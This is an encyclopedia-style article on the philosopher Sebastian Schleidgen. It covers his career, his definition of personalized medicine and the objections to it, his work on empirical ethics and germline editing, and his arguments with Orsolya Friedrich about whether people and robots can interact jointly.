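# Sebastian Schleidgen: medical ethicist and philosopher of human–machine interaction

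## Who is Sebastian Schleidgen, and how did he come to Hagen?

Sebastian Schleidgen is a German philosopher who works on medical ethics and human–machine interaction, the exchanges between people and systems such as robots, brain implants or diagnostic software. He began in medical ethics by studying personalized medicine, which uses molecular and genetic information to choose and time treatment. By 2020 he had joined the philosophers of medicine and technology at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a state university for distance learning. There he has written on neurotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and social robots, which are designed to communicate with people in ways that resemble human or animal behaviour. He has written most of his papers with others, and since joining Hagen almost always with the philosopher Orsolya Friedrich.

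### Konstanz, Tübingen and Harvard

Schleidgen was born in Hagen in 1980. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs up to his Munich post, he studied philosophy and sociology at the University of Konstanz, in the far south of Germany, from October 2000 to July 2007. He graduated with a Magister Artium, the older German equivalent of a master's degree. For two years from October 2004, he was also a research assistant in "Norm and Symbol", a large collaborative research centre funded by the German Research Foundation. He remained interested in social science after graduating. His first journal article, written with Michael Jungert and Robert Bauer and published in 2010, is about how empirical social science and moral theory can work together.

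In August 2007 he moved to Tübingen on a full doctoral scholarship from the same foundation. The scholarship was part of "Bioethics", a research training group for doctoral students working on related topics at the university's International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities. IxTheo, a library catalogue for theology, lists the group's full title in its record *Schleidgen, Sebastian* as "On the Self-Design of Human Beings by the Use of Biotechniques". The group held an international conference on human nature and self-design in the summer of 2009, and Schleidgen edited the resulting volume with Jungert, Bauer and one other colleague. He was a fellow at Harvard's philosophy department from September 2009 to March 2010, while still on the scholarship, which ended in July 2010.

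His own writing in these years started from a different subject. In 2009 he published a book, *Zukunft verpflichtet?* ("Does the future oblige us?"). Schleidgen's list of *Publications* gives its subtitle, which translates as "the concept of sustainability between contract theory and utilitarianism". Contract theorists derive moral duties from terms that people could agree on. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, whoever enjoys it. People who do not yet exist pose a problem for both theories. They cannot bargain or return a favour, so it is unclear how they could be party to a contract, and if their well-being counts in full, there may be so many of them that the living owe them almost everything. Sustainability is therefore a good topic for seeing how the two theories differ.

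A paper he gave at the 2008 World Congress of Philosophy in Seoul shows how he got from there to medicine, by a fairly abstract route through distributive justice rather than the care of patients. Its abstract, reproduced in the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, begins with the Brundtland report, the 1987 United Nations document that made "sustainable development" a political term. Schleidgen read the report as setting out a conception of justice, both among people now alive and between generations, in which everyone should have the chance to satisfy basic needs and later generations should keep that chance. If so, the demand applies to any political decision that affects those chances. He chose the decision whether to establish biobanks, the collections of human samples and data that medical researchers use.

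He continued to write about these questions. In 2010 he published a chapter on the history and criticism of contractualism. In 2011 he published a review of Amartya Sen's book on justice and, with two co-authors from medical ethics, a chapter on sustainable development in German health care. He returned to obligations to future people nine years later, in a paper on editing the genes of human embryos.

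### The Munich project

Georg Marckmann was a co-author of the health care chapter, and by the time it appeared he and Schleidgen were colleagues. In March 2011 Schleidgen became a research fellow at the Institute for Ethics, History and Theory of Medicine at LMU Munich. He worked there on "Individualized Health Care: Ethical, Economic and Legal Implications for the German Health Care System", a project funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. ("Individualized" is the usual German term for personalized medicine.) Schleidgen worked on subproject A, which dealt with the ethics.

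The work changed because a ministry that funds such research wants to know how a new technology will affect hospitals, insurers and patients. The first paper Schleidgen and Marckmann planned together was a report on how stakeholders in the German health system saw personalized medicine and what worried them about it. In 2011 they gave an interview for a magazine feature on the dangers of a good thing. In 2013 they published an article on whether the ethical problems of personalized medicine were new and, with three colleagues, a study of what the term means.

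Schleidgen still had broad interests. In his CV from this period, he lists moral philosophy first and medical ethics second, followed by metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and how anyone could justify them), political philosophy and decision theory.

### Between Munich and Hagen

The years after 2013 are harder to reconstruct. LMU Munich's page *Sebastian Schleidgen*, which stayed online after he left, lists a telephone number with the Heidelberg area code. That is weak evidence of a job there, but his co-authors make it somewhat stronger. Between 2017 and 2019 he published at least three papers with Eva Winkler and Christoph Schickhardt. Heidelberg University's *Winkler Eva Lebenslauf* identifies Winkler as head of the section for translational medical ethics, which concerns the stretch between laboratory research and treatment, at the National Center for Tumor Diseases in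 Heidelberg. The papers' subjects fit a cancer centre, such as how patients and oncologists judge the risk that someone could re-identify patients from shared genomic data, or how responsibility divides between doctors and the scientists who process their patients' data. So he worked with the Heidelberg group and may well have been on its staff. But he could also have written the papers as an outside partner, and no start or end date for a Heidelberg post is on public record.

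Schleidgen's time in Vallendar, a small town near Koblenz, is better documented. The third of the Heidelberg papers, *Applying systems biology to biomedical research and health care* (2017), lists his first affiliation as the Faculty of Nursing Science at the Philosophisch-Theologische Hochschule Vallendar, a Catholic college, so he was there by November 2017 at the latest. The cataloguers at IxTheo consulted his staff page there in June 2018, recorded the same employer and described him as a research fellow.

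The faculty at Vallendar was the first in Germany devoted to nursing science and, as late as 2021, still the only one. In April of that year, the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Pflegewissenschaft protested in its *Stellungnahme der DGP zur Schließung der Pflegewissenschaftlichen Fakultät der PTH Vallendar* (2021) against plans by the Pallottines, the Catholic society behind the college, to close the faculty. The closure is unlikely to explain Schleidgen's departure, because he was already signing as a member of the Institute of Philosophy in Hagen in September 2020. He gave that affiliation as first author of *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas*, mentioned above, in which he and six colleagues examined the ethics and law of using the CRISPR-Cas technique to change genes in a single-cell embryo. The paper also lists Vallendar among its affiliations, which suggests that the work began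 there or at least continued with people from there.

He therefore moved to Hagen sometime between June 2018 and September 2020. No public document gives a more precise date.

His doctorate is a larger gap in the record. Schleidgen was a doctoral student in Tübingen until 2010, but his CV lists no doctoral degree, and both the old Munich page and the library record list him as "M.A." In Hagen he is "Dr. Sebastian Schleidgen", for example in the philosophy institute's list of staff photographs, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Einzelfotonachweise* (2024). He probably took the degree after the middle of 2018, at least eight years after his scholarship ended, but this is uncertain because library records and abandoned staff pages are often out of date. None of these documents shows which university awarded the degree, when it did so, or what the thesis was about, so it is unclear whether he finished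 the project he had begun in Tübingen or wrote a different one.

### Friedrich and the Hagen group

Schleidgen and Friedrich knew each other's work before the work on robots and the first Hagen paper. In *Kohärentistische Rechtfertigung und abduktives Schließen in der angewandten Ethik*, Friedrich and Schleidgen (2019) wrote about a problem in the method of medical ethics. They focused on the approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, the most widely taught in the field. It rests partly on a morality that all reasonable people are supposed to share and partly on coherentism, the view that a moral judgement is justified when it fits with one's other judgements and principles. Critics had complained that the approach does not settle actual cases clearly enough.

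An earlier PhilPeople entry, from 2018, also lists Schleidgen and Friedrich together, along with Diana Aurenque and Rudolf Piston. It is for *Nietzsche, Foucault und die Medizin*, whose full title refers to philosophical stimulus for medical ethics. The entry covers seven pages in the *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger*, a journal of book reviews, so it is almost certainly a review of a volume with that title, with the reviewer and the editors wrongly listed as co-authors. Whichever of them edited the book, it must have come out by 2018, when Schleidgen's known employer was Vallendar. An existing collaboration is a plausible reason for his move to Hagen, though neither he nor Friedrich has explained it in print.

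Friedrich heads Philosophy IV, the university's chair for the philosophy of medicine and technology. She also leads a research group on "The Phenomenon of Interaction in Human-Machine Interaction", funded by a grant from the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether programme, which lets early-career researchers run their own groups. The grant was active by September 2019, since FernUniversität in Hagen's page *Elena Meidert* lists a research assistant on it from that month until February 2023.

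The group asks what happens to the idea of interaction when one of the parties is a machine. On the FernUniversität in Hagen's page *Human-Machine Interaction*, the members single out medicine as a field where the change is radical. A consultation used to involve a doctor and a patient, but it may now also involve software. Some devices come so close to the patient's body or mind that the group speaks of a possible "fusion". The researchers want to know what is new in kind about such relationships and how they affect individuals and society, especially what difference AI makes. Their programme includes ethics, but it begins with concepts, and much of it is philosophical anthropology, the study of what sort of beings humans are.

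The chair also runs continuing education in medical ethics and a series of public evenings on technology. The first evenings, in November 2020, covered AI in medical imaging and medical robotics. Later ones covered neurotechnology and psychiatry in 2021, care robots and explainable AI in 2022, and military robots in 2023. By 2024, speakers were discussing ChatGPT and who is the author of a machine-generated text.

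The publication list on the FernUniversität in Hagen's page *Philosophy IV* shows how central Schleidgen is to all this. It has 22 entries, nearly all from 2021 to 2023. He is an author or editor of 14, and Friedrich is also named on all 14.

Johanna Seifert co-wrote eight of them, which makes her the third regular member of the partnership. In December 2024 she was on the institute's staff with the title "Dr. des.", which German universities give to people who have passed the doctoral examination but not yet published the thesis. She is interested in the anthropology of technology and media, and is first author of the papers that compare social robots and "intelligent" brain devices with older ideas of what a human being is.

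Andreas Wolkenstein came to the partnership from neurotechnology. He and Friedrich had written together on brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity into commands for a machine, and edited a book on combining clinical neurotechnology with AI. The two worked with Schleidgen mainly on epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, for example by giving their word too little credit. The three published an article in 2021 on how brain devices with learning software might cause such injustice, and in 2023 they edited a German collection on the subject as volume 3 of the series *Ethik & Moral*. Schleidgen had been preparing volume 1, on whether we should always act morally, back in Munich.

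Selin Gerlek and Galia Assadi have smaller parts. Gerlek co-wrote two papers, one on how exchanging information with machines can change people's values and the other on the concept of interaction. She was also an editor of a volume on humans and machines in digital cultures, which Hagen's university press published in 2022, a year after a conference at Hagen with the same title. Assadi joined the Hagen group for the 2023 paper on interaction, which everyone in the group except Wolkenstein co-wrote.

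Schleidgen's post in 2026 is unclear. The last dated document that places him at the institute, a staff photograph list from December 2024, gives no job title. FernUniversität in Hagen's undated *Members & Committees* list names him and Friedrich as members of one of the university's research clusters. The two have continued to publish together, and in 2026 they and nine co-authors published a review of the state of neuroethics (the ethics of brain research and the devices that come out of it) in the journal *Ethik in der Medizin*. Two of the nine, Bert Heinrichs and Philipp Kellmeyer, had been guests at the Hagen evenings five years earlier.

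## What did he contribute to medical ethics?

Schleidgen's best-known work in medical ethics is a definition of personalized medicine. In *What is personalized medicine*, Schleidgen, Klingler and colleagues (2013) tried to settle the meaning of a term that people were using in quite different ways. Some thought medicine had always been personal and the term named nothing new. Others used it to mean care built around the needs of the whole patient, and still others to mean treatment aimed at subgroups of patients. Schleidgen and his colleagues thought this vagueness did harm, because people cannot usefully debate the risks of something they have not identified, and companies can make an appealing term mean whatever suits them.

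### Defining personalized medicine

The group wanted a precising definition, which sharpens an established but vague term while staying close to its actual use. They therefore began with how the term was used, but only in the scientific literature, because they expected scientists' definitions to reflect what the field could do and other people's to reflect hopes and interests.

They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles up to August 2012 with "personalized medicine" or "individualized medicine" in the title or abstract. The search found 2,457 articles. They excluded 145 that were not in English and obtained the full text of 1,443 of the rest, 683 of which contained a definition. They split each definition into ends (what personalized medicine is for) and means (how it gets there). In one definition, for example, minimizing side effects was an end and identifying biomarkers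 (measurable biological signs, such as a gene variant) was a means. The definitions yielded 1,459 ends and 1,025 means, including some unusual ones, such as a "tailored wellness plan for individuals".

The group could have kept the commonest elements and dropped the rest, but any cut-off would have been arbitrary. Instead they filtered the elements through six criteria, drawn from logic textbooks. An adequate definition must be:

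- necessary, so that no established term already has the same meaning
- neither too broad nor too narrow
- free of circularity
- free of redundancy, so that no part already follows from another
- consistent
- unambiguous

Schleidgen and his co-authors first removed research from the list of ends. Research in medical care always serves some further purpose, so they thought it inconsistent to call it an end. They excluded drug approval because it belongs to health policy rather than medicine and would have made the definition too broad. Prevention and treatment themselves already had names, so only an improvement in them could call for a new term. They then dropped safety, effectiveness and efficiency as redundant, because these are what people mean by an improvement in health care. The remaining ends were better tailoring and better timing. Among the means, they kept only information at the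 molecular level, because doctors had always asked about things like weight and family history, and only molecular information was new enough to justify a new term.

In the last and most important step, the authors replaced "tailoring" with "stratification", the sorting of patients into subgroups that tend to respond well to a drug. Taken literally, tailoring means finding the drug that works perfectly for one person. They thought this impossible because clinical trials test drugs on groups, so a doctor can only assign a patient to a suitable subgroup. They finally defined personalized medicine as the attempt to improve the stratification and timing of health care by using biological information and biomarkers related to genes, proteins, metabolism and the molecular pathways of disease.

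On this account, personalized medicine is an addition to standard care and has no special connection with a patient's wishes or a good doctor-patient relationship. Schleidgen and his co-authors therefore suggested "stratifying medicine" as a better name, less likely to raise false hopes.

They also pointed out that their result matched majority usage, since genetic information came up 417 times among the means and better-tailored treatment 308 times among the ends. The match holds for stratification by genes but hardly for timing. Only 13 of the 1,459 ends in their tables concern better timing, and the definition on Marckmann's lecture slides from April 2013 (Marckmann 2013) leaves it out. Much of the case for their definition therefore depends on the six criteria and how they applied them.

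### Objections to the definition

In *Conceptual and terminological confusion around personalised medicine*, De Grandis and Halgunset (2016) called this the most influential analysis of the term so far, but rejected most of it. They first objected to its method. Systematic reviews earned their reputation by combining clinical trials, where a good reviewer gives a large, careful trial more weight than a small one. Schleidgen and his colleagues instead gave all definitions equal weight, whether they came from a thorough study or a passing line in an editorial. If someone repeated the review, Schleidgen's own definition would count for no more than that line. This objection has limited force because the review only supplied candidate definitions, which Schleidgen and his colleagues then selected from using their criteria.

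The criteria are more open to criticism. Schleidgen and colleagues required a new term to name something new, which excluded one of the rival views they had started from, that personalized medicine has always existed. The same requirement counts against their own result, because "stratified medicine" and "precision medicine" were already in use for much the same thing. Judging what is too broad or too narrow also depends a lot on taste. De Grandis and Halgunset cite the claim that prevention and therapy together constitute health care, which would leave out palliative care. Schleidgen and colleagues had anticipated such complaints and replied that these terms are well established, so interpretation matters only at the margin, but palliative care is a fairly large part of health care.

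The group also, in effect, made researchers the only authority on what the term means. It had left out stakeholders, the parties with something to gain or lose, to keep out hype and commercial interests. But researchers also have a stake in personalized medicine, and hype helps them win funding. Patients, whose needs were supposed to come first, had no say. Erikainen and Chan (2019) make the same criticism in *Contested futures* and show that, by the 2013 definition, the European Union was misusing the term. The EU's 2015 definition links personalized medicine to patient-centred care, and its funding programmes had put more than €3 billion into research under that label.

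De Grandis and Halgunset would rather leave the concept open and find out what each party wants from it. They compare a word to a knife, which can be dangerously sharp for a child carving wood and still too blunt to fillet a fish. Their proposal also has a drawback, because an open concept doesn't tell an insurer deciding what to pay for whether "personalized" means a genetic test or a longer consultation. The 2013 definition describes well what biomedical researchers mean, but there is much less reason for anyone else to be bound by it.

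The World Health Organization and Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences also preferred the name "stratified", but Erikainen and Chan report that members of the British public found it inaccessible and that young people in particular associated it with racial profiling. In the United States, "precision medicine" became the preferred term instead. The idea behind the definition has lasted better than the name. Rauter, Wöhlke and Schicktanz (2021), for instance, describe the field in *My Data, My Choice?* as an ever more precise stratification of patients into subgroups. Yet the misunderstanding that worried the Munich group has persisted despite the change of name. In *SPARK*, a 2026 study of a workshop on precision medicine, medical and bioethics students mostly associated the term with personal and individual treatment at the start.

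### The stakeholder interviews

Schleidgen had his own reasons to be wary of stakeholders. Between May and July 2011 he interviewed 17 of them from the German health system for about an hour each. Four came from the pharmaceutical industry, three from health economics, and two each from basic research, clinical practice and law. There was one each from clinical research, regulators, the bodies that pay for care, and patient organizations.

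Schleidgen and Marckmann (2013) report in *Re-focusing the ethical discourse on personalized medicine* that 15 of the 17 respondents thought personalized medicine was still in its early stages, and the other two thought the approach unsound. Some answers matched the speaker's interests. The payers' representative called personalized medicine propaganda by drug companies that wanted higher prices for niche products. The patients' representative suspected the companies of slowing it down, because a drug sells less once doctors give it only to those it helps, but admitted having no evidence.

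The main finding was that most ethical concerns were about personalized prevention, although most respondents expected much more from personalized treatment. In prevention, doctors could predict some diseases that they had no way of preventing. Concerns about prevention included genetic privacy, discrimination at work, blame for one's own illness and the distress of a bad prognosis. For treatment, people mentioned mainly unequal access because of high costs and the risk of approving drugs after trials on very small groups. Schleidgen and Marckmann generalized that the less likely a measure was to come into use, the more problematic people found it.

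They also noticed that no respondent mentioned discrimination against patients whom a test identifies as unlikely to benefit from a drug. Since 2000, for example, German doctors have been able to prescribe the breast cancer drug trastuzumab (Herceptin) only after a positive test for the receptor it targets. A patient who tests negative may be labelled a "non-responder", which could count against her with an insurer or employer. The authors proposed prioritising concerns by how likely a measure is to come into use and how serious the harm would be, provided that both the measure and the harm are reasonably plausible.

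Seventeen interviews cannot establish a general rule, and the paper presents its rule as a hypothesis for larger studies. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that preventive tests tell healthy people about their future, which raises questions of privacy and distress regardless of how likely the tests are to come into use. Much more evidence is available now. *Patients’ and professionals’ views related to ethical issues in precision medicine* (Erdmann, Rehmann-Sutter and Bozzaro, 2021) draws on 92 empirical publications.

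The respondents' worries about personalized medicine were all already familiar from biobanks, genetic testing or other medical research. "Old wine in new bottles?", the other article that Schleidgen and Marckmann published in 2013, has the same theme. In its abstract, on PhilPeople, they treat personalized medicine as one more new technology with ethical implications, and one that is hard to assess for methodological reasons. Marckmann had already listed such difficulties in his lecture slides *Personalisierte Medizin* (2011), starting with the fact that the field is very mixed and has no clear definition or borders. His 2013 slides describe personalized medicine as an old paradigm with new methods. If that is right, it needs no special ethics. Schleidgen and Marckmann recommended assessing each measure separately, with the ordinary tools of bioethics.

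Schleidgen kept asking patients and professionals for their views, as in the 2019 paper on shared genomic data with the Heidelberg group. Its title, listed on PhilPeople, places the risk of re-identification between "minimal" and "greater than minimal", the categories that ethics committees use to decide how strictly to review a study.

### From facts to recommendations

Interviews can show what people worry about, but not what anyone ought to do about it, a gap Schleidgen had been writing about since his time in Tübingen. In *Mission*, Schleidgen, Jungert and Bauer (2010) described three ways in which empirical research can help moral theory. It can establish the conditions that require turning a basic principle into practical rules. It can check whether the conditions for applying a norm are met. And by observing what people do, it can show whether they follow the norms they have adopted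 and reveal new moral problems. Schleidgen and his co-authors favoured a "symbiotic" relationship, in which the two disciplines depend on each other's results but stay distinct.

*The use of empirical research in bioethics*, a 2017 survey in twelve European countries, found that only 62 of 175 empirical researchers had ever combined their data with a moral analysis. There is also no standard way of combining the two. According to *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships* (2024), one review of 33 publications found 33 different methodologies.

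Schleidgen returned to the problem in 2022, in two papers with the same five co-authors. Both concern bridge principles, the moral premises that link an empirical finding to a recommendation for action. In the first, led by Katja Kuehlmeyer, the six urged public health researchers to report their bridge principles openly, because these researchers often end a paper with advice without stating the moral reasons for it. The second, *How to derive ethically appropriate recommendations for action?* (Schleidgen, Kremling et al., 2022), sets out a general model with three levels.

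Their example is a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The top level is a general principle, to promote every person's wellbeing. The next is a more specific judgement, such as that nurses in a pandemic must keep residents free from physical pain. The bottom level is a recommendation, such as that nurses should screen for infection. The principle and the judgement each allow more than one option at the level below. The principle also supports a duty to protect residents' mental health, which may call for more contact when infection control calls for less. The duty to prevent pain could equally lead to a recommendation to replace some visits with video technology.

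Schleidgen and his co-authors call these links contingent but not arbitrary, because one can give reasons for choosing one over another. For screening, the link might be a version of the Pareto principle: one should act if acting harms nobody and not acting harms some people. The recommendation to screen follows from this principle, given that research showed people without symptoms were spreading the virus and there was no evidence that testing added medical risk.

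Critics can now challenge the premise that screening harms nobody. It may be false, because a resident who tests positive will probably have to isolate, and isolation can do harm. Had the researchers written only that homes should test everyone, that premise would have gone unstated. But the model cannot settle the dispute. Schleidgen and colleagues give no general test for choosing between bridge principles, and they accept that some will appeal only to people who already hold a particular moral theory. De Grandis and Halgunset had made a similar complaint about the 2013 definition, in which they saw value judgements passing as logic.

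### Editing the human germline

Germline editing changes genes in a way that descendants can inherit. In *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas*, Schleidgen and his co-authors test the usual objections against the case of a couple who both carry the gene defect for cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. On average, of every four embryos, one would develop the disease, two would be healthy carriers and one would not have the defect. Nobody can test a single-cell embryo without destroying it, so doctors would have to edit every one.

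Schleidgen and his co-authors imagine two ways of doing so. Doctors could correct the faulty gene, and the correction would pass to later generations. Or they could add a working copy of the gene together with a mechanism that cuts it out of the egg or sperm cells. The child would be healthy, but its children would inherit the family's original genes. Both cases assume that editing has become about as safe as established fertility treatment, which was not true in 2020.

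The second method avoids imposing edited genes on descendants who cannot consent. Whether it counts as therapy then depends on whether the edited embryo is the same individual as the unedited one and whether that individual stands to benefit. On the first question, the authors draw on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person's identity depends on the particular pair of cells they grew from. Editing does not change that origin. They conclude that, on these assumptions, a categorical ban would not be justified.

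They acknowledge that three of every four embryos would have been healthy without editing, so this is therapy without a diagnosis. They also note that the second method keeps the cure from being passed on to the patient's descendants, who may develop the disease, and that it is unclear whether this needs its own justification.

*Prozess oder Resultat?* ("Process or result?"), another paper from 2020, is about the word "modification", which is also problematic. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, people have intensely debated what counts as genetic modification in crops but have hardly discussed the same question in humans. The abstract names three possible meanings: processual, diachronic and class-based. On the most natural reading of these labels, an embryo is modified in the processual sense if someone has used an editing technique on it, in the diachronic sense if its genes differ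 from what they were before, and in the class-based sense if its genes differ from those of some comparison group, such as human beings in general.

In the first method of treating cystic fibrosis, an embryo without the defect would go through the procedure and keep the genes it already had, so it would be modified only in the processual sense. An embryo with the disease would have its genes changed to the version most people carry, so it would be modified in the processual and diachronic senses but not in the class-based one. German law prohibits the artificial modification of germline cells, and EU rules forbid clinical trials that modify a subject's "germline genetic identity". Such a ban covers both embryos if it is about the procedure, but if it is about the result, it may not cover the healthy one, and on the class-based reading it would not cover the cured one either.

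## Can people and robots really interact, in his view?

Ten years after defining personalized medicine, Schleidgen turned to another vague term, "interaction", which is common in debates about robots and brain implants. Schleidgen, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) found in *The concept of “interaction” in debates on human–machine interaction* that engineers, sociologists and philosophers mean quite different things by the word and often do not explain which meaning they intend. Two people can therefore argue about whether a nursing home resident is interacting with a robot, or whether the interaction is good for her, when they disagree only about what the word means.

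### Four questions about an interaction

A common dictionary definition of interaction is mutual or reciprocal action or influence. This doesn't specify who interacts, how, why, and where or under what conditions, and each discipline answers these questions differently. Schleidgen and his co-authors built a model from the four questions, called SMPC for subjects, modes, purposes and contexts, and used it to compare the disciplines.

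| Field | Subjects | Mode | Purpose | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, 1950s to 1980s | A user and a computer, as unequal parties | Exchanging data | Solving the user's problem | Mostly technical and mathematical work |
| Computer science since the late 1980s | Users and machines, increasingly as equal parties | Communication and dialogue | Developing and solving problems, changing an environment | Many different settings |
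| Game theory | Rational decision-makers | Choosing strategies | Maximizing rewards | A particular decision problem |
| Media studies that focus on messages | Users and media, with the focus on users | Selecting and controlling content | Communication | Settings where a medium carries the exchange |

Most sociological theories reserve interaction for humans because they require capacities such as intelligence, intentions or a shared language. The economist Herbert Simon instead expressed the amount of interaction in a group as I(t) = a₁F(t) + a₂A(t), where F(t) is how friendly the members are at time t, A(t) is how active the group is, and a₁ and a₂ are their weights. Bruno Latour, who described society as a web of relations between people and things, held that machines as well as humans could be parties to an interaction.

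Schleidgen and colleagues do not apply their model to a particular care robot, but Paro, a robotic baby seal that reacts to sound and touch, makes a good test case. According to *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, its designers chose a seal because they hoped people would more readily accept an animal that is not a common pet. The subjects are the seal and a resident, perhaps one with dementia. The mode of interaction is stroking and talking on her side, and moving and making noises on the seal's. Its makers' purpose is to engage her and improve her well-being. Her purpose may simply be to look after it, and the seal has none of its own. The context is a nursing home, which matters because, Schleidgen and colleagues point out, the same robot may affect a nursing home resident differently from a supermarket customer.

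Someone who thinks of interaction as an exchange of signals will say that the resident and Paro interact, but a sociologist who thinks each party must interpret what the other's actions mean will say they don't. They agree about everything Paro does and, in the model's terms, disagree about the mode.

The paper also distinguishes two properties of machines that people easily confuse. "Interactability" is how far a machine can interact, and "interactiveness" is how strongly it draws people into interacting. Paro, for example, can do very little, but people want to pick it up.

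The model works as a checklist that shows where two meanings differ but not which is better. Schleidgen and colleagues doubt that any single definition could be correct, since each discipline studies something different. The model's four headings also overlap. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) defines context as the attributes of the relevant agents, their environments and their associations that influence the interaction. This definition counts features of the person and the robot as context, whereas the SMPC model would put them under subjects.

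In 2023, Friedrich, Seifert and Schleidgen also edited *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, a German volume on the conceptual, social and ethical implications of new relationships between people and technology.

### The argument against joint interaction

In *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022) had already asked whether a person and a robot can do something together in the way two people can. They begin with a definition from psychology, in which joint action means that two or more individuals coordinate what they do in space and time to change something in their environment. Schleidgen and Friedrich prefer the term "joint interaction" because the understanding it requires comes from interacting.

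It is widely agreed that people can act jointly only if they understand each other well enough for the task. Each must know roughly what the other wants and intends in order to predict the other's actions and respond accordingly. If the same holds for joint action with robots, the person and the robot must also understand each other well enough. Schleidgen and Friedrich look for a sense of "understand" in which both could do so.

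Robot designers rely heavily on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits and mental states to nonhuman things. People assume that a robot with a face and a voice has knowledge, a character and attitudes, and some cooperate with it as they would with a person. Defenders of such designs regard this tendency as a useful tool rather than a mistake. Schleidgen and Friedrich accept that it makes people more willing to work with robots, but they think it creates only a one-way relation, in which people project their own attitudes onto the robot without the robot understanding them any better.

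Theories of communication do not help much either. In cybernetics, the study of information and control in complex systems, communication succeeds when the receiver accurately reproduces the sender's message. The mathematician Claude Shannon left meaning out of this model because it depends on the people involved and is hard to quantify. On this account, a robot that correctly transcribed "I'm cold" would have understood it, even if it did not register that the speaker might want a blanket. Schleidgen and Friedrich reject this account as too reductive to describe how people understand each other.

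The French phenomenologist Emmanuel Levinas took almost the opposite view. He held that we can never fully grasp other people, and that this difference between us is why we need to communicate at all. At most, we can keep testing our interpretations of them. On this view, interaction with robots may need a completely different account, but what that account would look like is an open question, so Schleidgen and Friedrich think Levinas does not settle the matter.

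Finally, they discuss theories of how people know what others are thinking. According to theory-theory, we use a tacit psychological theory, a set of everyday rules that link what people perceive, want and do. According to simulation theory, we put ourselves in the other person's place and work out what we would think or feel there. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, whose view is called interactionism, holds that we can often see emotions and intentions directly in people's movements and expressions, and hear their beliefs when they speak.

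To meet the first two accounts, a robot would need a wide range of mental states, including desires and emotions, as well as the psychological theory or the ability to simulate. To meet Gallagher's, it would need to have a body and engage with its surroundings in the same sense as a human being does. Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude that every account they examine either reduces understanding to too little or sets requirements that robots do not clearly meet. People and robots can cause events together, but "at least for the time being" they cannot interact jointly.

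This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list being complete. Schleidgen and Friedrich take their list of communication theories from the scholar Robert Craig, but they examine only two of his seven traditions. One of the other five, the sociocultural tradition, treats communication as how people produce and maintain a social order, and a robot that greets people and waits its turn might well take part in that.

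A more serious problem is that the standard for interaction rises during the argument. At first the parties need to understand each other only well enough to make the predictions the task requires, but by the end the robot needs something close to a human mind. A robot that hands someone a cup may only have to predict when the person's fingers will close around it. Schleidgen and Friedrich admit that statistical prediction seems to work well in many contexts, but they say little about why it isn't enough in those contexts.

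### Lower standards for robots

One response is to define social interaction in a way that requires less of robots. The philosopher Johanna Seibt points out that if social interaction required both parties to have the capacities of a moral agent, nobody could interact socially with a robot. Seibt therefore wants new concepts for "asymmetric" sociality, in which one party lacks those capacities. Seibt distinguishes five ways a robot can simulate an action, and these give different degrees of sociality.

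Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's "minimal theory of mind" also requires less. An agent need only track what others encounter (a simple kind of perceiving) and what they register (a rudimentary kind of believing).

Schleidgen and Friedrich reject Seibt's proposal on moral grounds. If we call someone a partner in a joint interaction, we expect them to take some responsibility and we owe them a certain kind of treatment. Counting robots as partners would mean either lowering these standards or applying different ones to people and robots. Schleidgen and Friedrich also reject the minimal theory of mind because they think it resembles Seibt's proposal.

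Neither reason is very strong. A word's moral drawbacks may be a good reason to use it carefully, but they do not show that what it describes does not exist. Butterfill and Apperly devised the minimal theory of mind to explain how infants, chimpanzees and mentally overloaded adults could keep track of what others believe, not to accommodate robots. If it is not enough for joint interaction, it is doubtful that a one-year-old who helps to stack blocks is interacting jointly.

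Seibt also seems to take the moral side seriously. In the Goethe-Institut interview *Social Robotics Learning How to Live With Robots*, Seibt calls social robots "quasi-social" agents and warns that researchers are far from able to assess the consequences of using them widely. Seibt also has a different view of what people do when they treat robots socially. According to Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be* (2024), Seibt speaks of "sociomorphing", meaning that people attribute cooperative abilities to a machine without necessarily taking it to be like a human. If so, the objection that people merely project human traits onto robots covers only some cases.

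In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) avoid the problem of double standards by giving each standard its own name. They distinguish four kinds of interaction, mainly by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether humans have anticipated everything it might do.

- In coordination, the two have separate goals but take account of each other. A virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's memory is an example.
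- In collaboration, they share a goal that the human has set, and the machine keeps to possibilities that its programmers foresaw.
- In cooperation, the human still sets the goal, but the machine may do things nobody anticipated. Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered planetary rover that keeps choosing winding routes through the shade. The scientists are baffled until they discover that unknown energy fields make these routes the ones that save power.
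- In social partnership, both parties are conscious and capable of empathy, and each can treat the other as an end in itself, Kant's term for someone who is more than a means to other people's goals.

A robot can therefore be a partner in a weak sense but not a social partner. Schmidt and Loidolt accept that collaboration and cooperation involve joint action, if "intention" means only tending towards a goal. Their position is close to Schleidgen and Friedrich's, but their reason is more direct. A machine that experiences nothing cannot commit itself to a plan or feel anything for its partner, however well it predicts what the partner will do. For the same reason, they prefer to call a machine reliable and keep the word "trust" for people, because trust concerns a person's good will.

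Their scheme has a weak point at its highest level. They say that we can partner with children, and with animals in farm work, but later restrict social partnership to "human-like" conscious agents, so it is unclear whether a sheepdog qualifies.

### Moral status without joint interaction

Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude that moral expectations of robots are not legitimate. They also write that nobody is justified in treating robots as moral subjects, who can bear responsibility, or as moral patients, whose interests others must take into account.

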